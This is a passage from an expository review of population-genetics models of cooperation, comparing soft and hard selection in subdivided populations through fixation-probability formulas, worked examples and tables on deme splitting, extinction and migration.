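Damore and Gore therefore recommend modelling the organisms' growth and interactions directly instead of using either general formula. They illustrate the danger with four graphs devised by the statistician Francis Anscombe, in which the points form a loose cloud, a curve, a straight line with one outlier and a vertical column with one distant point. All four have the same means, variances and regression line. If the horizontal axis showed an individual's type and the vertical axis its fitness, the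 Price equation would give the same change for all four populations, although quite different processes had produced them.

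## 2023 to 2026: the conditions under soft and hard selection

Between 2023 and 2026, Anne-Florence Bitbol's group at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne studied one simple game in subdivided populations, first under soft selection and then under hard selection. Under soft selection, a new cooperator is always less likely than a neutral mutant to take over the population. Under hard selection, it can be more likely to take over, but only if demes have few founders, the benefit of cooperation is many times its cost, and growth stops neither too early nor too late.

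### One game and two ways of founding new demes

Both models have D demes. Everyone in a deme plays the prisoner's dilemma with everyone else there, and an individual with average payoff π grows at the rate 1 − w + wπ. If the selection strength w is zero, all individuals grow at the same rate regardless of payoff. In the version with repeated cycles, each deme starts with B founders, grows for a time t, and is then replaced by a new deme with B founders drawn at random.

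The models differ in where the new founders come from. In the soft version, Moawad and colleagues fix in advance what fraction of a deme's founders comes from each old deme. The chance that a founder is a cooperator depends on the share of cooperators in its old deme, but not on how large that deme had grown. In the hard version, Ribière and colleagues pool all the demes and draw every founder from the pool, so larger demes supply more founders.

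The group had also compared the two rules for ordinary beneficial mutants, whose advantage does not depend on which other types are present. Abbara and colleagues found that their main conclusions held under both rules, but warned that the choice of rule could matter for cooperators.

### Worse than chance under soft selection

Moawad and colleagues posted the soft-selection results in 2023 and published them in *Physical Review E* in February 2024. They placed one cooperator among defectors and calculated its fixation probability, the chance that its descendants eventually make up the whole population. For a neutral mutant, which grows exactly like the others, this probability is 1 divided by the population size, because every individual is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later ones.

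Most of their calculations use a version without cycles. Each deme stays close to a constant size N while individuals reproduce and die at random, and migration is so rare that one type takes over a deme before the next migrant arrives. A cooperator then has to succeed twice. It must first take over its own deme, which for weak selection happens with probability

ρ_C = (1/N) × {1 − (w/2)[b + c(N − 1)]}

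A lone defector among cooperators has the probability ρ_D, which is the same expression with a plus sign in place of the minus. The single deme of cooperators must then take over the other D − 1 demes, one migrant at a time. If γ stands for ρ_D/ρ_C, the probability of this is

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ^D)

Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that a single cooperator takes over everything:

**fixation probability = 1/(ND) − (w/2N) × [b + c(N − 1)]**

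The first term is the neutral chance, and the second always reduces it. With five demes of 18, b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.001, the chance is about 1.06%, compared with 1.11% for a neutral mutant. Raising the benefit b from 2 to 20 lowers the chance further, to 1.01%, because a cooperator's help goes to everyone in its deme except itself.

The formula holds whenever each deme receives migrants at the same total rate as it sends them out. This includes demes arranged in a ring, a grid, or a clique, in which every deme exchanges migrants equally with every other. The formula's result is nearly the same as that for a single well-mixed population of the same total size.

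Moawad and colleagues also tried a star, in which a central deme exchanges migrants with outer demes that have no contact with one another. With the same numbers as before, a cooperator that starts in a random deme has a chance of fixation 4.8% below neutral if migration is equal in both directions. The gap never closes, but it narrows to 3.0% if each outer deme receives four times as many migrants from the centre as it sends there, and widens to 6.0% if the ratio is reversed. In the star, cooperators fare like any other mutant with a small, fixed disadvantage, here w[c + b/(N − 1)], which is the defectors' lead within a deme multiplied by the selection strength.

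These formulas assume rare migration. For frequent migration, the team simulated the version with cycles a million times for each setting. Cooperators still did worse than neutral mutants in the ring, the star and the grid. This also held under somewhat stronger selection, when growth depended exponentially on payoffs.

### Why networks of single individuals can differ

In earlier models, cooperation could succeed on a network without any differences in group output. Each position, or node, held one individual, which played the game with its neighbours. Whether cooperation succeeded depended on the update rule, which determined who died and who filled the empty place.

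For example, suppose that individuals form a ring in which a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors, and that each individual's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from its two neighbours. The cooperator at the border gets b − 2c and the defector next to it gets b. Under the Birth-death rule, individuals anywhere in the ring reproduce at rates set by their payoffs, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. The border moves only when one of the two individuals at the border replaces the other, and the defector always has the higher payoff.

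Under another rule, called death-Birth, a random individual dies and its two neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances that depend on their payoffs:

| Who dies | Competing cooperator | Competing defector |
|---|---|---|
| The defector at the border | b − 2c | 0 |
| The cooperator at the border | 2b − 2c | b |

In both rows the cooperator has the higher payoff if b is greater than 2c. The two competitors are on opposite sides of the empty place, so neither has helped the other. In the first row the competing defector has no cooperator beside it. On a finite ring of D individuals the exact condition is b/c > 2 + 4/(D − 4), so b/c must exceed 2.5 on a ring of 12.

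*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extended this to networks in which every individual spends the same total time interacting but may divide it unevenly among its neighbours. Under death-Birth, cooperation succeeds on a large network if b/c exceeds the effective number of neighbours, which counts frequent contacts more heavily than occasional ones. The same condition holds if a random individual reproduces and payoffs determine which neighbour its offspring displaces. If payoffs instead determine who reproduces or who dies in the population as a whole, cooperation is never favoured.

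In the deme model, cooperators compete for places with the same individuals they help. Migration then spreads whichever type has won inside a deme, at a rate that does not depend on payoffs, so neighboring demes do not affect which type wins. Moawad and colleagues call this a separation of scales, since cooperation takes place within demes and the network only connects them. They also point out that real microbes generally do not strictly follow update rules, which are assumptions about individual births and deaths, whereas experimenters can set and measure migration rates between demes.

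### One growth phase under hard selection

Ribière and colleagues let the demes grow and then merged them, so that cooperative demes would contribute more to the next generation. A deme's growth slows as it fills and stops at the carrying capacity K, which is the same for every deme. An uncrowded deme grows about 2.7-fold in one unit of time.

The result of a growth phase is easiest to read in terms of N, which now stands for the size a deme would reach by time t if the game had no effect:

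N = K / [1 + (K/B − 1)e^(−t)]

For weak selection, the change in the overall share of cooperators is then the difference between two terms:

- between demes, a gain of **w(b − c) × t(1 − N/K) × var(x_i)**
- within demes, a loss of **w[c × ln(N/B) + b × ln(B(N − 1)/(N(B − 1)))] × mean(x_i(1 − x_i))**

These are the two parts of the Price equation for this model. The first arises because a deme with a higher average payoff follows the same growth curve slightly faster. If its growth rate is higher by a fraction δ, then at time t it is ahead by δt units of time. In one unit it grows by a fraction of about 1 − N/K, so it is larger by a fraction of about δt(1 − N/K). This lead increases with time while there is room to grow and vanishes when N reaches K.

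The second term sums the defectors' lead within a deme, c + b/(N − 1), over the whole growth phase. The part due to the cost grows for as long as the deme does, but the part due to the benefit levels off because b/(N − 1) shrinks as the deme gets larger. For a deme with 10 founders, the logarithm that multiplies b stays below ln(10/9), or about 0.105, and passes half that limit by the time the deme has doubled in size.

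In Ribière and colleagues' example of five demes with 20 founders each and room for 1,000, the starting shares of cooperators are 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, which gives a variance of 0.089 and a mean of x_i(1 − x_i) of 0.161. With b = 10, c = 1 and w = 0.001, the formulas give the following changes in percentage points:

| Growth time | Deme size | Gain between demes | Loss within demes | Change in overall share | b/c needed for a gain |
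|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 0.076 | 0.021 | +0.055 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 291 | 0.170 | 0.051 | +0.120 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 752 | 0.099 | 0.066 | +0.033 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 998 | 0.002 | 0.071 | −0.069 | no ratio is enough |

The changes are tiny because selection is weak. The overall share peaks around time 3, when the demes are less than a third full, and drops below its starting value a little after time 5.5. The last column gives the benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperators would have gained by that time. Once the demes are nearly full, the benefit hurts cooperators more within demes than it helps them between demes, so raising it increases their loss.

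### A full cycle

The five demes in this illustration differ much more than random founding would make them. In a full cycle, the founders of each deme are a random sample of B individuals from the merged population, drawn as if each were put back before the next draw. If the overall share before sampling is X, then on average

- var(x_i) = X(1 − X) × (D − 1)/(DB)
- mean(x_i(1 − x_i)) = X(1 − X) × (B − 1)/B

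The first line is Hamilton's variance, X(1 − X)/B, multiplied by (D − 1)/D. When there are few demes, part of the randomness changes the overall share across all founders instead of making the demes differ. The variance is 80% of Hamilton's with five demes and 99% with a hundred.

Putting these averages into the two terms gives the expected change over one cycle:

**expected change in X = w × s × X(1 − X)**

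where

s = [(D − 1)/(DB)] × (b − c) × t(1 − N/K) − [(B − 1)/B] × [c × ln(N/B) + b × ln(B(N − 1)/(N(B − 1)))]

Ribière and colleagues call s an effective fitness. Cooperators gain on average if s is positive and lose if it is negative. Because s does not depend on X, this condition is the same whether cooperators are rare or common. The stable coexistence and threshold shares in Melbinger, Cremer and Frey's models do not occur here, because every additional cooperator increases a deme's growth by the same small amount.

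As a worked example, take five demes with 10 founders each, a carrying capacity of 1,000 and a growth time of 3.

1. *Size.* A deme grows from 10 to N = 1,000/(1 + 99e^(−3)), which is about 169.
2. *Gain between demes.* The factor t(1 − N/K) is 3 × 0.831 = 2.49. Multiplying by (D − 1)/(DB), which is 4/50, gives 0.1995(b − c).
3. *Loss within demes.* The two logarithms are 2.825 and 0.0994. Multiplying both by (B − 1)/B, which is 0.9, gives 2.543c + 0.0895b.
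4. *Sum.* Subtracting the loss from the gain leaves s = 0.110b − 2.742c.

Cooperators therefore gain if b/c is greater than about 25. The benefit adds 0.1995b between demes, but cooperators lose 0.0895b from it within demes, which offsets almost half of that addition.

Under soft selection the first term of s would disappear, and no benefit would be large enough for cooperators to gain. If only a fraction h of the founders comes from the demes in proportion to their size, the first term is multiplied by h. With a benefit 50 times the cost, cooperators in this example gain only if h exceeds about 0.72.

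### How long to grow and how many founders

The required ratio depends strongly on when the demes merge. For the same five demes it is lowest at a growth time of about 3:

| Growth time | Deme size at merging | b/c needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15 | no ratio is enough |
| 1 | 27 | 55 |
| 2 | 69 | 28 |
| 3 | 169 | 25 |
| 4 | 355 | 30 |
| 5 | 600 | 58 |
| 7 | 917 | no ratio is enough |

The failure at long times is the familiar one, since all the demes fill up to the same size. For very short growth, s is approximately

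s = −t × [c + (b − c)/(DB)]

which is negative whatever the benefit. With many demes the second part vanishes and only −tc remains, so cooperators lose exactly what cooperating costs them, as in Hamilton's random groups of 1975.

A longer period of growth helps cooperators, as it did in Fletcher and Zwick's random groups, because a cooperator's companions come to include its descendants. The formula for s also gives how long this takes and when crowding ends the advantage.

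The number of founders matters even more. At a growth time of 3, with the same carrying capacity, the required ratios are:

| Founders per deme | 5 demes | 100 demes | Very many demes, long growth without crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 18 | 10 |
| 20 | 66 | 44 | 20 |
| 50 | 420 | 210 | 50 |

With 50 founders, a growth time of 3 leaves the demes half full, so crowding also raises the ratio. As B becomes very large, s approaches −tc, and cooperators lose regardless of the benefit.

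A benefit-to-cost ratio of 10 or 25 may be attainable for a molecule that a whole culture can use, since its total benefit may far exceed the cost of making it. For the bacteria in the 2009 experiment, the growth rates that Cremer and colleagues estimated correspond to a benefit roughly 130 times the cost when producers are rare. Wells with two or three founders need a ratio of about 3. The comparison is loose because selection in that experiment was far too strong for these formulas to be accurate.

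### Long growth and Hamilton's rule

The last column of the table comes from a simple limit. If the carrying capacity is so large that crowding never sets in, N/K is close to zero and ln(N/B) is simply t. For long growth, the terms proportional to t outweigh the logarithm that multiplies b, and s is positive if

(D − 1)(b − c) > D(B − 1)c

which rearranges to

**b/c > (DB − 1)/(D − 1)**

For five demes with 10 founders each, this limit is 49/4, or 12.25. So with a carrying capacity of 1,000, even the best growth time requires about twice the ratio that unlimited growth would. For a hundred demes the limit is 10.1, and it approaches B as the number of demes grows.

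The condition b/c > B can be rewritten as b/B > c, which is Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of 1/B. This is the relatedness within demes that have grown from B random founders. Melbinger and colleagues' condition for rare cooperators in demes that merge early has the same form.

In this limit, the cooperators' gain also keeps growing, but only because the formulas assume weak selection. For the five demes with starting shares from 0.10 to 0.90, the cooperators' overall share rises by about 0.064 percentage points per unit of time under this approximation, so after 800 units they would make up more than 100% of the population.

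Without the approximation, the growth equations give an overall share of cooperators that peaks at about 74% after about 750 units of time and falls below one half after about 2,200. By then nearly everyone descends from the deme that started with 90% cooperators, and defectors have become the majority there too. This solution ignores only the small correction for a cooperator not being its own partner.

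No deme could grow for 750 units, because the number of its cells would have more than 300 digits. With w = 0.001, any real growth phase therefore ends while the approximation is still good. But the time of the peak is inversely proportional to w, so with w = 0.1 the peak would come after only seven or eight units. A deme grows at least a thousandfold in that time, which bacteria in a laboratory can easily do.

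### Starting from a single cooperator

An average gain does not guarantee that a new cooperator survives, since the founders of the next demes may not include any of its descendants. Ribière and colleagues therefore also calculated the fixation probability under hard selection. For any starting composition it is

**fixation probability = X + ΔX + w × s × DB × X(1 − X)**

Here X is the starting share, which is also the neutral fixation probability, and ΔX is the change during the first growth phase, which depends on how cooperators are distributed at the start. The last term is the sum of the expected gains from all later cycles. Each cycle contributes w × s × X(1 − X), but random sampling reduces X(1 − X) by an average fraction of 1/(DB) per cycle as the population drifts towards a single type. The expected gains therefore form a geometric series that adds up to DB times its first term.

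For a single cooperator, X is 1/(DB) and the formula reduces to

fixation probability = 1/(DB) + ws

A single cooperator is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral mutant exactly when s is positive, which is the condition for cooperators to gain on average over a cycle. The lone mutant has no other cooperator to help it, but this doesn't change the condition, because random founding gives cooperators no special access to one another. They gain only from what their own descendants do for each other.

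The variances confirm this. With five demes of 10 and a single cooperator, the cooperators' shares of the demes are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The variance of these shares is 0.0016 and the mean of x_i(1 − x_i) is 0.018, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.089. Random founding produces the same ratio on average whatever the cooperators' overall share, so the gain and the loss always balance at the same value of b/c.

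The threshold depends on the starting point. If one of the five demes starts with only cooperators and the other four with only defectors, cooperators can only gain during the first growth phase, because no deme is mixed. With a growth time of 3, they are then more likely to take over than neutral mutants with the same 20% share if b/c is above about 17.5. Between 17.5 and 25, their share falls on average in every later cycle, but the initial gain outweighs those losses.

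The team checked the formula for a single cooperator's chance of taking over by simulating 100 million populations at each value of b/c, with five demes of 10, a growth time of 3 and w = 0.0005. They needed that many runs because the differences are small. A neutral mutant takes over in 2% of cases, while the formula predicts 1.92% for a cooperator when b/c is 10 and 2.14% when it is 50. The simulations agreed very well with the formula, and the cooperator's chance passed 2% at the predicted ratio of about 25. In a single well-mixed population of 50 founders, a cooperator did worse than a neutral mutant at every ratio.

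In these simulations, only the sampling of founders was random. When the team also let individual cells divide at random times, the cooperator's chance rose further, as expected from the 2010 to 2015 models of random growth. No formula yet covers this case, but the simulations suggest that cooperators meeting the calculated threshold will also succeed under random growth, and that some falling short may too.

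### Where the formulas apply

The fixation formula holds only when w is far below 1/(DB), the inverse of the total number of founders. That limit is 0.02 for five demes of 10 founders, and about 0.0014 for the 288 wells of the 2009 experiment, which had two or three founders each. Non-producers in that experiment had an advantage of about 5%. The more usual approximations allow stronger selection, but they assume that each deme has many founders, and cooperation fails in such demes. Ribière and colleagues chose a method that works for small demes but only under weak selection. No one has yet found conditions that cover both small demes and strong selection.

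The 2026 model also assumes complete mixing, so cooperators avoid the competition among relatives that cancels their gain in Taylor's viscous population. The model therefore does not show how cooperators would fare under hard selection on a ring, a star or a grid, which Ribière and colleagues name as a next step.

The model is less favorable to cooperators than some real cases because its fixed carrying capacity rules out group fixation. In Bruger's *Vibrio* cultures, for example, cooperative demes also ended up larger.

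## 2006 to 2026: models in which cooperation affects splitting, density, extinction or migration

In the models of growth and merging, a cooperative deme contributes more because it is larger when the demes merge. In other models, it contributes more because it splits more often, survives more often or sends out more migrants. In still others, cooperation or its loss changes who interacts with whom, for example when defectors lower a population's density until most of its groups are tiny.

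### Demes that split

In Traulsen and Nowak's 2006 model, a deme holds at most N members, but a cooperative deme reaches that size sooner and so splits more often. The condition given earlier for this model is b/c > 1 + N/D + λ/q, where D is the number of demes, q is the probability that a full deme splits when it gains a member, and λ is the probability that an offspring migrates. This condition assumes weak selection, many demes, and rare splitting and migration.

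The term N/D comes from the mutant's first task, taking over its own deme. Without migration, it succeeds with the same probability, ρ_C, as under soft selection. Its deme must then replace all the others. A deme of cooperators grows faster than a deme of defectors by a fraction w(b − c), so for weak selection it succeeds with probability

(1/D) × {1 + (w/2)(b − c)(D − 1)}

The product is larger than the neutral chance, 1/(ND), when b/c > 1 + N/(D − 2), which is close to 1 + N/D if there are many demes. For five demes of 18 individuals, the benefit must be more than 7 times the cost, whereas no benefit was large enough in the earlier example with soft selection and the same demes.

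A type can gain demes through splitting or through migration, and the term λ/q compares the two. For each birth in a full deme, cooperators gain w(b − c)q because their demes split more often. Defectors gain about wcλ because a defector that migrates into a cooperative deme is more likely to take it over than a cooperator that migrates into a deme of defectors. Cooperators gain more than defectors if (b − c)q > cλ, or b/c > 1 + λ/q.

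Simpson's paradox occurs here because cooperators lose on average in mixed demes but can still gain overall. As in the haystack model, nearly all the gain comes from pure demes.

When a deme splits in this model, one of the two halves replaces a deme chosen from the whole population. *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) points out that earlier models of group selection all made demes compete globally in this way. If demes compete mainly with their neighbours, a cooperative deme often displaces another cooperative deme, and the gain from splitting shrinks. Taylor found the same problem for individuals.

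Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) made the conditions for cooperation harder still in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*. Their 1,000 demes form a ring, and each holds about 100 individuals regardless of how cooperative it is. Each deme also plays a prisoner's dilemma with its two neighbours, in which cooperating lowers its own payoff by c and raises theirs. Cooperation is therefore a disadvantage both within and between demes.

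Whether it survives depends on which deme a splitting deme replaces. Consider a block of pure cooperator demes beside a block of pure defector demes, with b = 2.5 and c = 1 as in the simulations. Each deme pays its own cost and receives the average benefit from its two neighbours:

| Deme | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperators, inside their block | 1.5 |
| Cooperators, at the border | 0.25 |
| Defectors, at the border | 1.25 |
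| Defectors, inside their block | 0 |

If demes with higher payoffs split more often and replace a random neighbour, the border moves in the defectors' favour, because the defector deme at the border has a payoff of 1.25 and the cooperator deme has 0.25. If a splitting deme instead replaces the neighbour with the lower payoff, the cooperators' block can only grow. A cooperator deme at the border then replaces the neighbouring defectors (1.25) rather than the neighbouring cooperators (1.5), while a defector deme at the border replaces the neighbouring defectors (0) rather than the neighbouring cooperators (0.25). This works whenever b is more than twice c, the same threshold as for single individuals on a large ring under the death-Birth rule.

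The simulations, in which individuals can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1, agree with this. When a splitting deme replaced a random neighbour, cooperation disappeared even without selection within demes. When it replaced the worse neighbour, cooperation persisted over a range of strengths of within-deme selection. Cooperation also persisted, at a somewhat lower average level, when a badly performing deme died and its better neighbour split to fill the gap. Choosing the best deme in the whole population to split was not necessary and often reduced cooperation. More uneven splitting raised cooperation, because the two halves then differed more.

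On a grid of 50 by 50 demes, with b = 4.5, the average level of cooperation settled at 0.59, or at 0.51 when selection within demes was twice as strong. Once the average is steady, cooperation's gains between demes only offset its losses within them, so Simpson's paradox strictly occurs only while the average is still rising.

### Demes that change in size

Competition among relatives is weaker if a productive deme can grow. Killingback, Bieri and Flatt used this effect in a 2006 model with limited migration and demes of varying size. Altruism evolved, and they claimed that kin selection could not sufficiently explain why. Grafen replied in *Detecting kin selection at work using inclusive fitness* (2007) that the model falls within Hamilton's theory, and showed how to calculate the relevant relatedness. His reply is persuasive, because limited migration makes neighbours related, while variable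 deme size removes the fixed number of places for which relatives compete in Taylor's model.

Fu and Nowak (2013), in *Global Migration Can Lead to Stronger Spatial Selection than Local Migration*, also let the sizes of demes vary but kept the total population constant. A cooperative deme can then grow at the expense of all the others. Mutation keeps producing both types, and cooperation counts as favoured if cooperators make up more than half of the population on average. Under weak selection, a single number σ summarises the effect of the population's structure, and the condition is

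b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1)

In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, and no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. If σ is 2, the benefit must be more than 3 times the cost, and if σ is 3, more than twice. Fu and Nowak found that, over a wide range of conditions, migration to any deme favored cooperation more than migration only to the next deme, even though cooperators stay closer together when migrants move only to the next deme. Any gain by cooperators here is a Simpson's paradox, because everyone in a deme interacts with everyone else in it and defectors do better in every mixed deme.

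In another model the effect on size is indirect. Jordan, Hutzenthaler and Metzler (2025), in *Selection for altruistic defense in structured populations*, studied animals that defend themselves against parasites. Defenders die at a slightly higher rate than non-defenders, but they slow the growth of the parasites in their deme, so the deme supports more animals and sends out more migrants. An earlier analysis had found that defenders take over if their extra death rate is less than a certain limit, assuming weak selection, slow migration and many large demes. One can write that limit as the product of two quantities:

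- the fraction by which a deme would grow if its share of defenders rose from 0 to 1
- the rate of births plus deaths per animal, divided by the number of animals in the deme

The second measures how quickly chance makes the demes differ. Suppose a deme has 500 animals, each with birth and death rates of 1, and a deme of defenders would be 50% larger. The limit is then 0.5 × 2/500, or 0.002, so defenders can bear a death rate up to 0.2% above normal. Chance makes large demes differ more slowly, but this does not lower the limit in the full formula, because a larger deme also gains proportionally more from defence.

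The limit still predicted the outcome well in simulations with a finite number of demes, both in those with 50 demes and in others with different patterns of migration. A defender's descendants benefit from living among fewer parasites, so Jordan and colleagues also checked whether defence was a real sacrifice. They found that defence could spread even when it reduced an individual's own long-term success. They describe this as a Yule–Simpson effect, another name for Simpson's paradox.

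A stronger effect of cooperation on deme size can hurt cooperators, because it also enlarges mixed demes. In the growth-merging model of *Emergent cooperative behavior in transient compartments* (Arenzon and Peliti, 2023), a deme founded by three cooperators and one defector ends up with 16 defectors if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is 2, and with 64 if it is 3. Pure cooperator demes fill to the same limit in both cases, so raising the benefit can let defectors displace cooperators.

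### When defectors thin out the population

Cooperators can also recover because of the damage defectors do. In *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006) modelled a population without lasting demes. Individuals meet in random groups drawn from n sites, some of which are empty. Each cooperator contributes c, the group's contributions are multiplied by a factor M, and everyone present gets an equal share. An individual that is alone does not play the game.

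A cooperator in a group of S individuals gets back M/S units for each unit it contributes. If M is 5, it gets back 0.63 in a group of eight and 2.5 in a pair. A cooperator therefore gains from its own contribution if the group is smaller than M and loses if the group is larger. Whatever the group's size, a defector does better than a cooperator in the same group by c.

In a dense population most groups are large, and defectors spread. Payoffs then fall, deaths outnumber births, and more sites become empty. Groups shrink until contributing again raises a player's own payoff. Cooperators then recover, and the population grows again. With eight sites and M = 5, cooperators do better on average than defectors whenever fewer than about 62% of sites are occupied. With M = 2.3, the threshold is about 12%.

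Such a sparse population may die out before it recovers. The point at which the two types can coexist becomes unstable when M falls below

n × (n^(1/(n − 1)) − 1)

which is 2.77 for eight sites and 3.04 for twelve. In a correction to the original paper, Hauert and colleagues reported that stable cycles of cooperators and defectors occur just below this value, but only in a very narrow range. At lower values the population goes extinct. Even well above it, a population can disappear if it starts too sparse or with too many defectors.

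If we treat each group as a deme that lasts for one interaction, Simpson's paradox occurs whenever cooperators recover, because defectors do better in every mixed group while the overall share of cooperators rises. This is Hamilton's result for weak altruism in random groups, except that population density determines group size. The mechanism does not favor strong altruism, because it depends on cooperators sharing in the benefit they produce.

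The theoretical model that Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues used alongside their gentamicin experiment works in nearly the same way. One difference is that a lone cooperator benefits from its own contribution, so it can reproduce when the population is sparse, while a lone defector gets nothing. The simulated population starts with only cooperators, then repeatedly collapses after mutant defectors invade and recovers.

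In the experiment, the first collapse hardly changed the share of producers, because each well had started with about 10,000 cells and the wells therefore had nearly the same mixture. Producers gained only in the second round, when each well had few founders. The team sees a resemblance to Simpson's paradox, but the gain was clearest when wells of pure producers were compared with wells of pure non-producers, and that comparison doesn't involve producers losing share within mixed wells.

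### Demes that die out

Extinction changes the weights of the demes in the same way as unequal growth. In the three-deme example under soft selection, the demes return to equal size after growth with cooperator shares of 0.70, 0.45 and 0.20, so the overall share falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Now suppose that there are many demes of each kind, and that each deme dies out with a probability of e times its share of defectors. The survivors then have the following overall share:

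| e (chance that a deme of pure defectors dies out) | Overall share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.479 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.524 |

Cooperators gain if e is greater than about 0.72. This gain is a Simpson's paradox even though every surviving deme has the same size. If all demes were equally likely to die out, the cooperators' share would stay at 0.45.

*The role of selective extinction in promoting cooperation* (2025) analyses a fuller model, in which demes send migrants to a common pool in proportion to their fecundity and migrants from the pool refill extinct demes. Extinction that strikes all demes equally suppresses cooperation, probably in part because it replaces related neighbours with a random sample of migrants. Cooperation can win if a deme's risk of extinction also rises with its share of defectors and this added risk passes a critical level. The demes'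 unequal contributions to the migrant pool already create a moderate degree of hard selection, but this is not enough for cooperation to win in this model.

*The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* considers groups that are more likely to survive when they have more cooperators. It finds that the emergence of cheaters can promote the long-term survival of cooperators and can even be essential for it.

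### Who leaves, and from where

Moawad and colleagues had found that cooperators fail under soft selection when migration ignores what happens inside a deme. Kroumi (2025), in *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, made migration depend on it. All demes have the same fixed size and are equally likely to produce the next offspring. Defectors' offspring migrate at a low constant rate. Cooperators' offspring migrate more often the more defectors there are around their parent, with an extra probability proportional to

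a(1 − x)^γ

where x is the deme's share of cooperators and a sets the strength of the response. If γ is small, even a few defectors make cooperators leave. If it is large, they leave only when defectors are very common.

When the constant rate is very low and demes are large, Kroumi's formula for the fixation probability gives a simple condition for the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if γ < 2 and

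a > 3γ(γ + 1)c / (2 − γ)

| γ | Share of cooperators in the demes that send out most extra migrants | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | a > 1.5c |
| 1 | 50% | a > 6c |
| 1.5 | 40% | a > 22.5c |
| 2 or more | 33% or less | no response is enough |

Kroumi's explanation is that sensitive cooperators escape from defectors and cluster together, but the equations suggest that the cause is which individuals the offspring replace. An offspring that stays at home replaces a member of its own deme, while one that migrates replaces a member of an average deme. Leaving a deme therefore tends to spare whichever type is more common there than in the average deme. Extra migration helps cooperators only if it comes mostly from demes with more cooperators than average. With a high γ, it comes mostly from defector-rich demes, so cooperators that leave those demes harm their own type.

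The condition does not include the benefit b, because every deme produces the same number of offspring and helping neighbours therefore gives cooperators no advantage. A type that lost c in payoff without helping anyone would spread just as well if its offspring migrated in the same way. Cooperators can become more common overall even though their lower payoffs put them at a disadvantage in every mixed deme. This has the form of Simpson's paradox, but cooperation does not cause it. The effect disappears at high rates of ordinary migration, because the demes no longer differ.

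Prigent and Mullon's *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal* gives a rule that seems opposite to Kroumi's. In their model, all offspring, whatever their type, disperse with a probability that depends on how many adults in their deme cooperated. Those that stay compete for a fixed number of places. If dispersal does not depend on cooperation, cooperators spread only when their own share of the benefit exceeds the cost, as in Taylor's model. If offspring are more likely to leave a deme with one cooperator than a deme with none, cooperation can spread even when that share does not exceed the cost, because the additional offspring that cooperation produces move away instead of displacing relatives.

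Prigent and Mullon let this habit evolve together with cooperation. In demes of four, with a cost of 0.3 and a benefit of 1 shared equally, a cooperator gets back only 0.25 from its own contribution. Cooperation still often evolved from nothing to fixation if offspring already left more readily when there was one cooperator and dispersing was risky enough. Simulated populations remained stuck in defection when 5% of dispersers died. When 85% died, they switched between full cooperation and full defection, and spent more time cooperating.

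The risk of dying during dispersal matters because it determines how many offspring disperse anyway. By the standard formula for the best fixed rate, about 81% leave when 5% of dispersers die, and about 15% leave when 85% die. In the second case, most neighbours are relatives competing for the same places, so sending surplus offspring elsewhere makes a large difference. However, defectors can sometimes invade if offspring leave more readily from a deme with a single defector than from a fully cooperative one.

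These cooperators have fewer offspring than the defectors in their deme and still spread, so Simpson's paradox occurs here too. The benefit matters, unlike in Kroumi's model, because it produces the extra offspring that leave the deme.

### More exports or different company

The models divide as follows:

| Model | What cooperation changes | Do cooperative demes export more? | Does it change who meets whom? |
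|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and Nowak | how often a deme splits | yes | no |
| Ispolatov and colleagues | the payoffs of neighbouring demes | only if their neighbours cooperate | yes, by clustering cooperative demes |
| Fu and Nowak | the size of a deme | yes | no |
| Jordan and colleagues | the number of parasites, and so the size of a deme | yes | no |
| Hauert and colleagues | the density of the whole population | yes, at any density | yes, by changing the size of groups |
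| Selective extinction | the survival of a deme | yes | no |
| Kroumi | how many offspring leave | yes, if γ is low | only slightly |
| Prigent and Mullon | how many offspring are born and leave | yes | only slightly |

Small groups and clusters help cooperators by making demes more different from one another or by returning more of the benefit to those who provide it, but cooperators gain overall only if demes contribute unequally to the whole population. If every group in Hauert and colleagues' model left the same number of offspring, or every deme on Ispolatov and colleagues' ring left exactly one descendant deme, selection would be soft and cooperators would decline.
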